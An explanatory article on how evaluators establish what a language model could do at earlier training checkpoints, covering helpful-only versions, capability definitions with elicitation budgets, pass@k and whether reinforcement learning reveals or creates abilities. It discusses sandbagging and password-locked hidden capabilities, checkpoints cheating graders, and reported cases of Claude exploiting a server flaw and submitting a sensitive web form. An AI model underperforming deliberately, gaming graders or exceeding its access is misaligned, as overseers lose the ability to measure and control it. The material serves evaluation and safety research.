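# Establishing what an AI model could do at an earlier training checkpoint

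## Training checkpoints and why an earlier one matters

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of a language model's weights that its developer saves at one moment of training. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step and that determine how the model responds to any input. One training run produces many checkpoints, and the public usually sees only the last. An earlier one may have had an ability that the released model does not show, or a habit that later training changed, and people inside and outside the company sometimes have good reason to find out. This is difficult because a test score depends on the testing method as well as the checkpoint's abilities, so a low score can have many causes.

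### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. Many developers end this stage with a shorter period of training on carefully chosen text, which they call midtraining.

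The base model is the model that pretraining produces, before any further training. It continues text and does little else. If it receives an exam question, it may answer it or write more exam questions, since web pages contain both kinds of continuation.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses, and trains the model to predict the responses just as it earlier predicted web text. Many developers follow this with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a program that checks a calculation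 or runs code, or a second network that imitates human judgements.

Safety training applies the same methods to different material, such as demonstrations of refusals or rewards for declining to help with a weapon. It does not have to come last. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers may train for refusal and for other goals together. In that case, no checkpoint from before the safety training has the finished model's skills, so anyone who wants to test a model with those skills but without the safety training has to build one.

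Fully open projects show how much a developer can keep. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Instella-MoE, a language model trained on AMD hardware, released checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, along with the data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols. The open OLMo models have more closely spaced checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests one OLMo model on school mathematics at 25 checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, which ended after 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from midtraining. For some other tasks, it uses a checkpoint trained on only 5 billion tokens. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several OLMo models stage by stage and gives each checkpoint's hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact revision of the files, which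 lets two laboratories confirm that they are testing the same checkpoint.

A checkpoint is also only one part of a product. A refusal may come from the weights or, as Bowen and colleagues note, from a separate classifier that the company runs alongside the model. The same checkpoint can therefore appear to refuse a request on a public website but answer it on a researcher's machine without the classifier.

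### Helpful-only versions and repeated testing

Commercial developers publish far less about the stages in between, and mostly in system cards, which report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. In a short passage headed "Iterative model evaluations", Anthropic explains that it takes snapshots at various points in training and also has other versions of the model during training, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards. The card's results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place unless it indicates otherwise, so any results for earlier snapshots or other versions appear only as marked exceptions.

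A helpful-only model follows instructions and does not refuse harmful ones. Evaluators want such a version because refusals hide ability. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, evaluators cannot tell whether it could. The term's meaning varies, however. In the passage on snapshots, the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards". In the chapter on biological risk, it is a version from which Anthropic has removed them, and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it is a variant with "reduced safety training". A model that never had safety training, a model that had it and lost it, and a model that had less of it are different checkpoints and could well score differently. Bowen and colleagues similarly criticized the older label "low-refusal" because Anthropic had not explained how often the models under that label still refused.

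Anthropic ran its automated biological and chemical tests of Mythos Preview on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score across the checkpoints for each test. It did this to estimate the model's ceiling, which a single checkpoint can fall short of by chance. Small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are common and hard to interpret. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), one model's chance of solving a command-line task at least once in eight attempts fell from 46.1% to 39.3% over 20 steps of reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six tasks out of 89, which may not reflect a loss of skill. Taking the maximum of several noisy scores tends to overstate the ceiling a little, but overestimating a hazardous ability is better than underestimating it.

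Some tests also take so long that developers can't wait for the final model before starting them. Anthropic had experts probe a helpful-only version of an earlier Mythos Preview snapshot for dangerous help. It used the same version in uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Because the snapshot and the final model had similar automated test scores, Anthropic was confident that their dangerous abilities were comparable. This inference is reasonable, but it is only as reliable as the automated tests, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most objectively scored evaluations. Two models that both score near the top of a test may still differ in ways the test can't detect.

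A series of snapshots also shows where the scores are heading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company evaluates several snapshots throughout training, then bases its decision on both the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it.

### When someone needs to know about an earlier checkpoint

A released model's refusals offer protection only while they stay in place. Bowen and colleagues list the ways they fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals. Customers of a fine-tuning service can train the refusals away. Intruders or insiders may steal the weights, and if the company has published the weights, anyone can modify them. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a model with dangerous abilities and firm refusals may be fit for restricted use over the internet, but that the company should keep the weights private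 and should not offer fine-tuning until it has highly reliable safeguards. Tests of the refusals alone could not support that conclusion. A helpful-only or earlier checkpoint can provide evidence about the underlying abilities, although an attacker who removes the released model's refusals gets a model whose skills may differ from those of the earlier checkpoint. If the company has kept the earlier weights, a thief could also take those.

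Another reason to examine an earlier checkpoint is that training can hide a bad tendency without removing it. Suppose a developer catches an intermediate checkpoint cheating on its tasks and trains against the cheating, and the final model then passes every test. The tendency may be gone, or it may now appear only in circumstances the tests do not cover. An evaluator can study the intermediate checkpoint, where the cheating was still visible, to learn what form it took and where to look for remnants. This question arises for Mythos Preview, because the severe incidents that Anthropic observed with it all involved earlier versions, from before some of its most effective training interventions.

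Companies also use their models before releasing them. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving its staff an early version of Mythos Preview for widespread use, and later acknowledged that it had not been aware of the level of risk at the time. Some models stay inside the company for months. Summarising an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Tests of publicly available models in those months would have missed them.

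A company's internal version of a model can also be stronger than the one it releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. He finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the release to stay under a threshold in its own safety policy. He bases this on the gap between the versions and the company's motive, but ordinary changes in training could have produced the same gap.

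Investigators and courts ask what a model could do at a particular time. If a model did damage in March, they need to know what the version running in March could do, and testing the version on sale in December would not establish that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Such an agency might reasonably ask which version had acted and what else that version could have done.

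In November 2026, METR looked back at the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could not reach a firmer conclusion about the threshold, although it had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data. This suggests how hard it is to establish what a model could do at an earlier date, even less than four months later.

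### Checkpoints A, B and C

In a hypothetical example, a developer saves three checkpoints of one model and runs the same test of a hazardous skill on each. A checkpoint's score is the share of tasks it completes.

| Checkpoint | Point in training | Use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | End of pretraining (the base model) | None outside the training team | 2% |
| B | Midway through post-training | The company's own staff | 35% |
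| C | End of post-training | Released to the public | 4% |

B may have scored higher than A because post-training taught the model something new. Alternatively, A may already have had the skill but failed the test because a base model continues text instead of carrying out instructions. The evaluators may have given B better tools or more attempts. The post-training data may have contained some of the test tasks, or close copies of them, in which case B reproduced memorized answers that it could not have worked out. B may also have found a shortcut that satisfied the grader without doing the task.

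The fall from B to C is just as open to interpretation. C may still have the skill but refuse to use it. Later training may have damaged or erased the skill, either on purpose or as a side effect of teaching the model other things. C may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, either by its own choice or because the developer trained it to. The evaluators may have tested B as a helpful-only model and C with all its classifiers switched on, in which case they were comparing two products more than two sets of weights. And if the developer chose B because it had the highest score among dozens of snapshots, part of the 35% may be luck.

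Chance matters most when comparing A with C. If the test has 100 tasks, scores of 2% and 4% differ by only two tasks. That difference doesn't establish that the released model is more dangerous than the base model, or that the two are equally harmless.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and they have very different consequences. A thief who steals C's weights gains little if C has lost the skill, but may gain most of what B could do if C only refuses.

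### What it could do and what it would do

All the numbers in the example measure the model's capabilities, meaning what it could do. They don't measure its disposition, or propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. For instance, they don't show what B would do in ordinary use if it had access to the company's servers and met an obstacle to finishing its task. B might have had the hazardous skill but never used it unless somebody asked, or it might have been a mediocre attacker that tried to get around every restriction it met.

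A model's behavior is some evidence of what it can do. If the logs show that B broke into a server, B was able to break into that server, at least under the conditions of that day. But months of good conduct don't show that B lacked a skill, because B may have had no occasion to use it.

The two questions also call for different tests. To find out what B could do, an evaluator tries to get its best performance, using expert prompts, good tools, many attempts and perhaps some further training to remove refusals. Finding out what B would do requires leaving it unchanged and reproducing the conditions in which people used it, including the instructions and permissions. Training that removes B's refusals also changes its dispositions, so anyone who needs to answer both questions should keep an untouched copy of the weights.

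## What it means for a checkpoint to have a capability

Two evaluators who mean different things by "could" may run the same tests on an earlier checkpoint and reach opposite conclusions about what it could do. They need to agree on a definition before they look at the scores.

### Doing the task when asked

On the simplest definition, a checkpoint has an ability if it does the task when asked, but one success is not enough. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would occasionally answer a question correctly, but nobody would say it can answer questions.

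One failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental slips, ambiguous wording and errors in reading off the model's answer as other possible causes. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, which suits its purpose of finding weaknesses that new training data could repair. But a model that refuses every question about pathogens also fails consistently, as does checkpoint A if it answers exam questions with more exam questions. The definition therefore counts both models as lacking the ability being tested, even if their weights contain the relevant knowledge.

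One repair is to say that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one combination of prompt, sampling settings and tools. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning practitioners already work with this idea. It handles refusals, since a jailbreak counts as one of the conditions, but it also credits models with abilities they lack. A prompt could include the answer to every sum and tell the model to repeat it, and the model would then count as able to add even though it was only copying. Similarly, a model that had memorized a published test would get full marks on it but might fail every new question.

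### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis. On their view, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

In this sense, a model tries to add when "it is adding" explains its output better than rival explanations such as "it is copying a number from the prompt", so trying doesn't require intentions. An evaluator can test this by changing the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model fails the test if it is following an instruction to say 57 whatever the question, because it still says 57 when the numbers change. The evaluator then calculates the success rate using only the outputs that are attempts.

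This could greatly change the result for checkpoint C, which completed 4 of 100 tasks. If C refused 90 tasks and tried 10, it succeeded on 40% of the tasks it tried, slightly above B's overall rate of 35%. But those 10 tasks may have been unusually easy or innocent-looking, and Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of tasks.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to handle. A model that deliberately added one to every sum would pass the test for trying, since its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, and the evaluator would mistake its wrong answers for honest failures. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior can't settle every case and that researchers may have to examine the computations inside the model.

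They also discuss a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try a given task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to call it able to do the task. One solution they consider is to require that the model have an available action that would lead to success, and to measure availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries out the action. This leaves open how small that probability can be before the action no longer counts as available.

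Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. If the fine-tuning took very little compute, they count that success as a sign that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of compute needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

### A definition with a budget

Evaluators can build the cost of elicitation into the definition itself. Let θ stand for a checkpoint's weights, T for a task and b for a budget. The checkpoint's capability is then

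Cap(θ, T, b) = the highest success(e, θ, T) over all elicitation procedures e with cost(e) ≤ b.

An elicitation procedure is anything an evaluator does to bring out the checkpoint's best performance, such as writing a prompt, connecting a tool, drawing many samples or fine-tuning. Success is the share of test items that the checkpoint then completes. The items must be new to the model and absent from the prompt, so that the checkpoint gets no credit for answers it memorized or was given. The budget limits the number of training examples, the amount of computing, the attempts per item and the days of an expert's time.

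Evaluators no longer have to decide whether each output was an attempt at the task. If a better prompt or some fine-tuning overcomes a refusal and fits within the budget, the definition counts the resulting performance. A larger budget can't reduce the capability, because every procedure that fit the smaller budget also fits the larger one. Evaluators also have to choose a threshold, such as completing half the items, to turn the performance figure into a yes or no.

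Which checkpoint was more capable may then depend on the budget. With a plain prompt and one attempt per item, B scores 35% and A scores 2%. With a thousand training examples for each, A might score higher. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for deployed systems, with budgets for resources used at run time, such as tokens, time and memory. It separates the decision rules that a system's information and tools make possible from those the system can carry out within a budget, and shows that an upgrade can enlarge the first set while making performance worse at a given budget.

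Liu's example has two bits, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The older system receives only one bit, so it can't do better than chance. The newer system receives both and could in principle always be right. But if the only rule it can carry out within the budget gives the opposite of the right answer, it is always wrong.

The simplest budget is a number of attempts. If a checkpoint solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use pass@k in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* to define capability separately for each problem. They call a problem feasible if p is at least 0.125, so that eight attempts give one success on average. They consider it beyond the model if p is below about 0.023, a limit they derive from 128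 attempts without a success, and they call problems in between transitional. These thresholds are conventions, and even at p = 0.125 all eight attempts fail about a third of the time.

### Accessible support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. This set is nearly useless for a language model, because the last step of the calculation gives every token, and therefore every text, at least a tiny probability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead propose accessible support, the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. One of those budgets limits how far training may move the model's probabilities from their starting point.

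They offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept and don't specify a single way to measure it. The definition of capability above can make it more exact. For a given budget and threshold, a checkpoint's accessible support is the set of tasks on which Cap(θ, T, b) reaches the threshold.

Li and Liu connect this idea to training through a formula. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards good responses but penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response y to a prompt x is

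q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies what is already there. For a correct answer with an original probability of 0.001 to become as likely as a wrong one at 0.5, its reward must be higher by β × ln 500, or about 6.2β. If the original probability is zero, no reward can raise it.

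Li and Liu distinguish four regimes by how close the model is to producing a behavior before post-training. In the *demonstration-covered* regime, the model already produces the behavior readily and the training examples include many instances of it, as when a developer teaches a consistent answer format. In the *tail* regime, the model rarely produces the behavior in a single attempt but does so across many samples. A checkpoint that solves a problem once in 200 attempts looks quite capable to someone who can run a thousand attempts and check the results, even though it looks incapable on an ordinary test.

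The *barrier* regime covers tasks in which success depends on a chain of unlikely steps. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five independent steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, well below their lower threshold. They expect 128 attempts to produce no correct solution, and they hold that a model lacks the capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling.

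That conclusion depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes and whether they can check each step. With a 0.0024 chance of success per attempt, 128 attempts have about a 27% chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator who can check each step and repeat only the failed ones needs about 17 steps on average, whereas sampling whole solutions takes about 410 attempts, or some 2,060 steps. If the chain had 20 such steps, sampling whole solutions would take nearly 29 billion attempts on average, while checking step by step would take about 67 steps. The procedure can therefore determine whether the same weights solve a task in a practical number of steps, which is why Li and Liu associate barriers with search, tools and feedback on intermediate steps.

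In the *unsupported* regime, the model never produces the behavior, so training has no successes to reinforce unless new information comes from outside. Li and Liu formally describe this as the behavior having an original probability of zero, which they say almost never occurs in a language model. It is more useful to use their looser description, that the behavior is out of reach for a given model, budget, and training process. A stronger base model or new data may bring it within reach.

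### Cases that test the definition

Training can teach a randomly initialized network almost anything that a network of its design can learn. With an unlimited fine-tuning budget, every checkpoint from a run would therefore have about the same capabilities, including the one saved before the first step. So the budget has to limit both the examples and the computing used for fine-tuning.

Restricting which weights an evaluator may train is not enough to establish that a checkpoint had a capability. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of small, randomly initialized networks and trained only the outer layers, which translate tokens into numbers and back. The wider networks reached 100% accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks, including ten-digit addition and checking whether brackets balance. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the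 random layers already contained the necessary computations and lacked only a suitable encoding. In a separate test with narrower networks, those with frozen inner layers memorized about 5% of random associations, while fully trained ones memorized about 80%.

It would be strange to say that this result shows an untrained network can add, since the training examples determined which of the network's many possible computations the outer layers used. As a control, an evaluator who fine-tunes an old checkpoint can run the same procedure on a random network of the same design. If the random network does equally well, the checkpoint's success isn't evidence of anything particular to that checkpoint.

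Unlimited sampling has a similar effect, because it eventually produces any text, including a working exploit for any flaw. Limiting the number of attempts mostly solves this problem, but somebody still has to recognize the successful one, and pass@k assumes a perfect checker. Testing whether an exploit works may take seconds, while testing a laboratory protocol may take weeks and require a laboratory. A realistic budget therefore includes the time and equipment needed to identify the right answer.

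In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a secret password, then used them to test elicitation methods. In their terms, such a model possesses the capability but doesn't exhibit it without the password, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know the password.

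Typing a password takes almost no effort, but guessing it could take more resources than any evaluator has. The word "cost" in the definition must therefore refer either to using a procedure or to discovering it. It should refer to use when the question is what the checkpoint could do, because a password of a few characters is far too short to teach a model a skill, so any skill it unlocks must already be in the weights. The difficulty of discovery matters for the separate question of what an evaluator could have found out.

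A dictionary in the prompt differs from a password because it can supply the capability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues count only "reasonable" prompts, which don't themselves supply the capability, so they would not say that a model can translate French words merely because it does so with a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Liu proves that missing information can limit a system however long it reasons. If two situations look identical to the system but call for opposite answers, it can't be right more than half the time on an even mix of the two. Supplying one distinguishing fact removes this limit.

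The practical solution is to specify the available information as part of the task. "Name the missing ingredient" and "complete the procedure, given the ingredient" are different tasks, and a checkpoint may fail the first and pass the second. The second task is the better measure of danger if the ingredient's identity is widely published. If only a few specialists know it, a test that supplies it will overstate what the checkpoint could do for an ordinary user.

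If a student fails an exam in the morning, spends the day with the textbook and passes in the evening, most people would say that the student couldn't do the subject that morning but could learn it quickly. A checkpoint that passes a test after some fine-tuning on a manual is much like that student. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately don't count abilities that appear only after fine-tuning as ones the model possesses, though they note that people with access to the weights could exploit them. That omission would be serious for someone worried about stolen weights, because a thief could fine-tune the model on the same manual.

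Evaluators can avoid much of the disagreement over whether a checkpoint has a capability by reporting the smallest budget at which it reaches the threshold, along with the teaching material that budget includes. A checkpoint that needs 50 examples is much closer to having the capability than one that needs 5 million, even if both score zero when simply asked to do the task.

### Had, discoverable and known

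The password case showed that a checkpoint can have an ability that its evaluators can't find. Three claims about a past checkpoint therefore need to be kept separate. The checkpoint *had* the ability if some procedure within the stated budget would have brought it out, even one that nobody had invented yet. The ability was *discoverable* if a competent team could have found and run such a procedure with the knowledge and resources of the time. The developer *knew* of the ability if its tests or other evidence had established it. Each claim implies the ones before it, but not the reverse.

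Suppose the developer tests B in March with the best methods of the day and gets 35%. Two years later, researchers invent a better way to elicit the skill and get 70% from the stored weights within the original budget. The weights haven't changed, so B could already complete 70% of the tasks in March, although the developer knew of only 35%. If the new method depends on two years of research across the field, the higher figure was probably not discoverable in March. It would have been discoverable if another laboratory had published the method in February, even if the developer never tried it. Courts and regulators may have their own standard for how much effort the developer owed to the search.

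In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that image generators could produce some images earlier in training than prompts could elicit them. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which the training data had left out. For a time the models failed, but at those same checkpoints the researchers could get small blue circles by directly altering the models' internal representations. Prompting succeeded only substantially later in training, so testing with prompts alone would have dated the ability too late. These were toy models of coloured shapes, and the researchers hypothesise that the finding extends to larger generative models.

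Better methods can also overstate what B could do. If the new procedure fine-tunes B on solutions written by a much stronger model from two years later, B may learn the skill from those solutions, and the 70% would then describe a checkpoint that didn't exist in March. Similarly, B with software from two years later is a different system from B with the software of March. A budget of $10,000 also buys more computing each year, so a comparison across time should count training examples and computing operations rather than money.

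Which claim matters depends on why someone is asking. To assess damage that B did in March, investigators need to know what people could get it to do with the methods and tools available that month. If someone stole the weights in March, later methods and tools matter too, because the thief can use them as they become available.

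## Did later training reveal the ability or create it?

In the running example, checkpoint B scored 35% on a test of a hazardous skill, while checkpoint A, the base model that B came from, scored 2%. Someone who wants to know what A could do might argue that B is only A with some extra training, so A could do whatever B can. The argument is tempting because a trained model is much easier to test than a base model. It has three premises:

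1. B can do the tasks, so its score doesn't come from memorized answers or a shortcut past the grader.
2. B's weights came from A's through training that the evaluators know about.
3. That training, together with the tools and attempts B had in the test, fits within the elicitation budget set for A.

If all three are true, the training is one of the procedures that count towards A's capability under the definition in the previous section, so the conclusion follows.

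Checking that B can do the tasks requires new tasks that it wasn't trained on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavily trained model whose answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It had learned to write down an answer without any working. On unfamiliar problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, so its training score was a poor guide to its ability. Confirming that B came from A requires the developer's records, since a developer may average several checkpoints or restart training from a different one.

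The training that turns checkpoint A into checkpoint B usually exceeds the budget for testing A. Reinforcement learning, for example, can use hundreds of thousands of graded attempts, far more than most people would allow for a test. When the training exceeds the budget, B's success shows only what A could become. To find out whether A could have done the tasks with less training, evaluators can go back to A and let it try many times.

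### What repeated attempts reveal

Pass@k, introduced in the previous section, is the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 0.27, so pass@64 is about 73%. Pass@256 is over 99%.

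An average score doesn't show how p varies between problems. If A solved two of the 100 tasks every time and never solved the others, its score would still be 2% after 64 attempts at each task. If it had a 2% chance on each attempt at every task, it would solve about 73 of them. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate pass@k for each problem separately and average the results. Their calculated curves closely matched the measured ones.

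Evaluators don't know p, so they draw n samples for a problem and count the c correct ones. They then estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

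### Evidence that training mostly reveals

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

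| Problems | Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Used in training | 256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New | 1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| New | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

Training greatly improved the model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved slightly more problems than the trained model. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual reasoning.

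Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen. On a test with two problems, a base model might have success rates of 10% and 5%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from 7.5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 98% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves only 50%.

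Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid solution. A lucky guess is even less likely in programming, where the answer has to pass a set of tests. In one list of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. Only one of the 20 was new, and the trained model failed four that the starting model had solved.

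Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most probable next token, but solved afterwards. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single random attempt was 23.5%, so it could already solve these problems before reinforcement learning, though not reliably.

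Prompting can produce much of the same improvement as reinforcement training. In another test on GSM8K, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the reinforcement-trained model reached without examples.

Some apparent gains in skill are really improvements in how a model presents its answers. Du and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it only when it gave the right answer inside a required marker. Its score under this strict rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but its accuracy with the marker ignored rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features, to find which features training had strengthened. Most concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols. Adding these features to the original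 model's activity raised its score under the strict rule to 19.2% without changing its weights.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning leaves a model's reasoning bounded by its base model. Their results don't fully support such a general claim, because the programming list contains an exception and their evidence that the base model was likely to produce the trained model's solutions comes from only two problems. But the results show that a large rise in single-attempt scores is weak evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the skill. The four lost programming problems also show that a later model's failure doesn't establish that an earlier one would have failed.

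### Evidence that training can create

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that their starting model couldn't solve at all. They adapted a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and they invented a programming language for the solutions so that the model couldn't have seen any during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes containing a given colour sequence. The starting model, which had 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

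Training with a pass/fail reward alone did not work, because the algorithm strengthens attempts that score better than others at the same puzzle, and it has none to strengthen when they all score zero. The researchers therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that each program passed. After this stage, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but the algorithm could now strengthen those occasional successes. When the researchers switched to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly. The final model solved all the puzzles in a separate test set.

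Relative to a budget of 128 attempts, this training created an ability, but that conclusion depends on the budget. At the study's default of 768 attempts per step, the 450 steps alone used about 345,000 graded attempts. An evaluator who allowed that much training would have to count the ability as latent in the starting model, but few would call that a test of what the model could already do.

Wang and colleagues show that training on easy tasks can enable models to solve harder ones. They trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, such as arithmetic written in coded letters, and tested them on problems that chain two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems met the researchers' threshold for solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%.

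The models didn't need a separate skill to solve long problems. In the earlier five-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% lifts the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24% to about 17%. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, although the models might have shown it before training if given a budget that allowed step-by-step checking.

Longer training may also add ability. When Du and colleagues trained a model for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, its accuracy regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems. Repeated sampling would be needed to establish that the starting model couldn't already solve those 13.

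Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find which parts of a model's answers account for the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, this training had raised a base model's single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write each solution, but inserted the trained model's next token whenever the two models' choices differed. These substitutions, at only about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

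Four percent of an average response is about 250 tokens, and 250 well-placed tokens from a model that is better at mathematics can contain a lot of mathematics, so that result doesn't show that the base model already had nearly all the skill. When the researchers inserted the token the base model ranked highest at points of disagreement, after the same opening word, they recovered only about half the gain. The other half depended on choices the base model wouldn't have made by itself.

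The opening word is better evidence of a latent ability. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain, even though the word contains no mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which makes a model's likely responses even likelier without any training. If reinforcement learning only sharpened existing preferences, power sampling should have recovered much of the gain, but it gave no consistent improvement on AIME, though it helped a little on easier problems.

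### Why the results differ

Difficulty explains much of the disagreement. The 29 problems that Du and colleagues examined were ones the base model often solved, while Sun and colleagues chose puzzles it never solved. Du and colleagues' results on two test sets also varied with difficulty. Worked examples in the prompt recovered nearly all of training's benefit on GSM8K, but only about a third on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. On MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%.

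The reward determines what training can find. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome-level rewards, which arrive only at the end of a response, from step-level rewards, which grade the stages along the way. With an outcome-level reward and 16 attempts at a problem, the pass@k formula gives the chance that training has any success to reinforce. That chance is about 28% if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, but only 0.016% if each has a one in 100,000 chance. Training of this kind will therefore mostly improve what the model can already do occasionally. Partial credit can let the model make progress before its first complete success, but on a harder family of factory puzzles, Sun and colleagues' model never solved one completely, even with partial credit.

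The length of training also matters, because different changes happen at different times. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in layout-related features, while reasoning improved more slowly. If Sun and colleagues had stopped 400 steps after switching rewards, they would have concluded that their method had failed. But more training doesn't always help. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 on new problems was lower after 450 steps than after 150.

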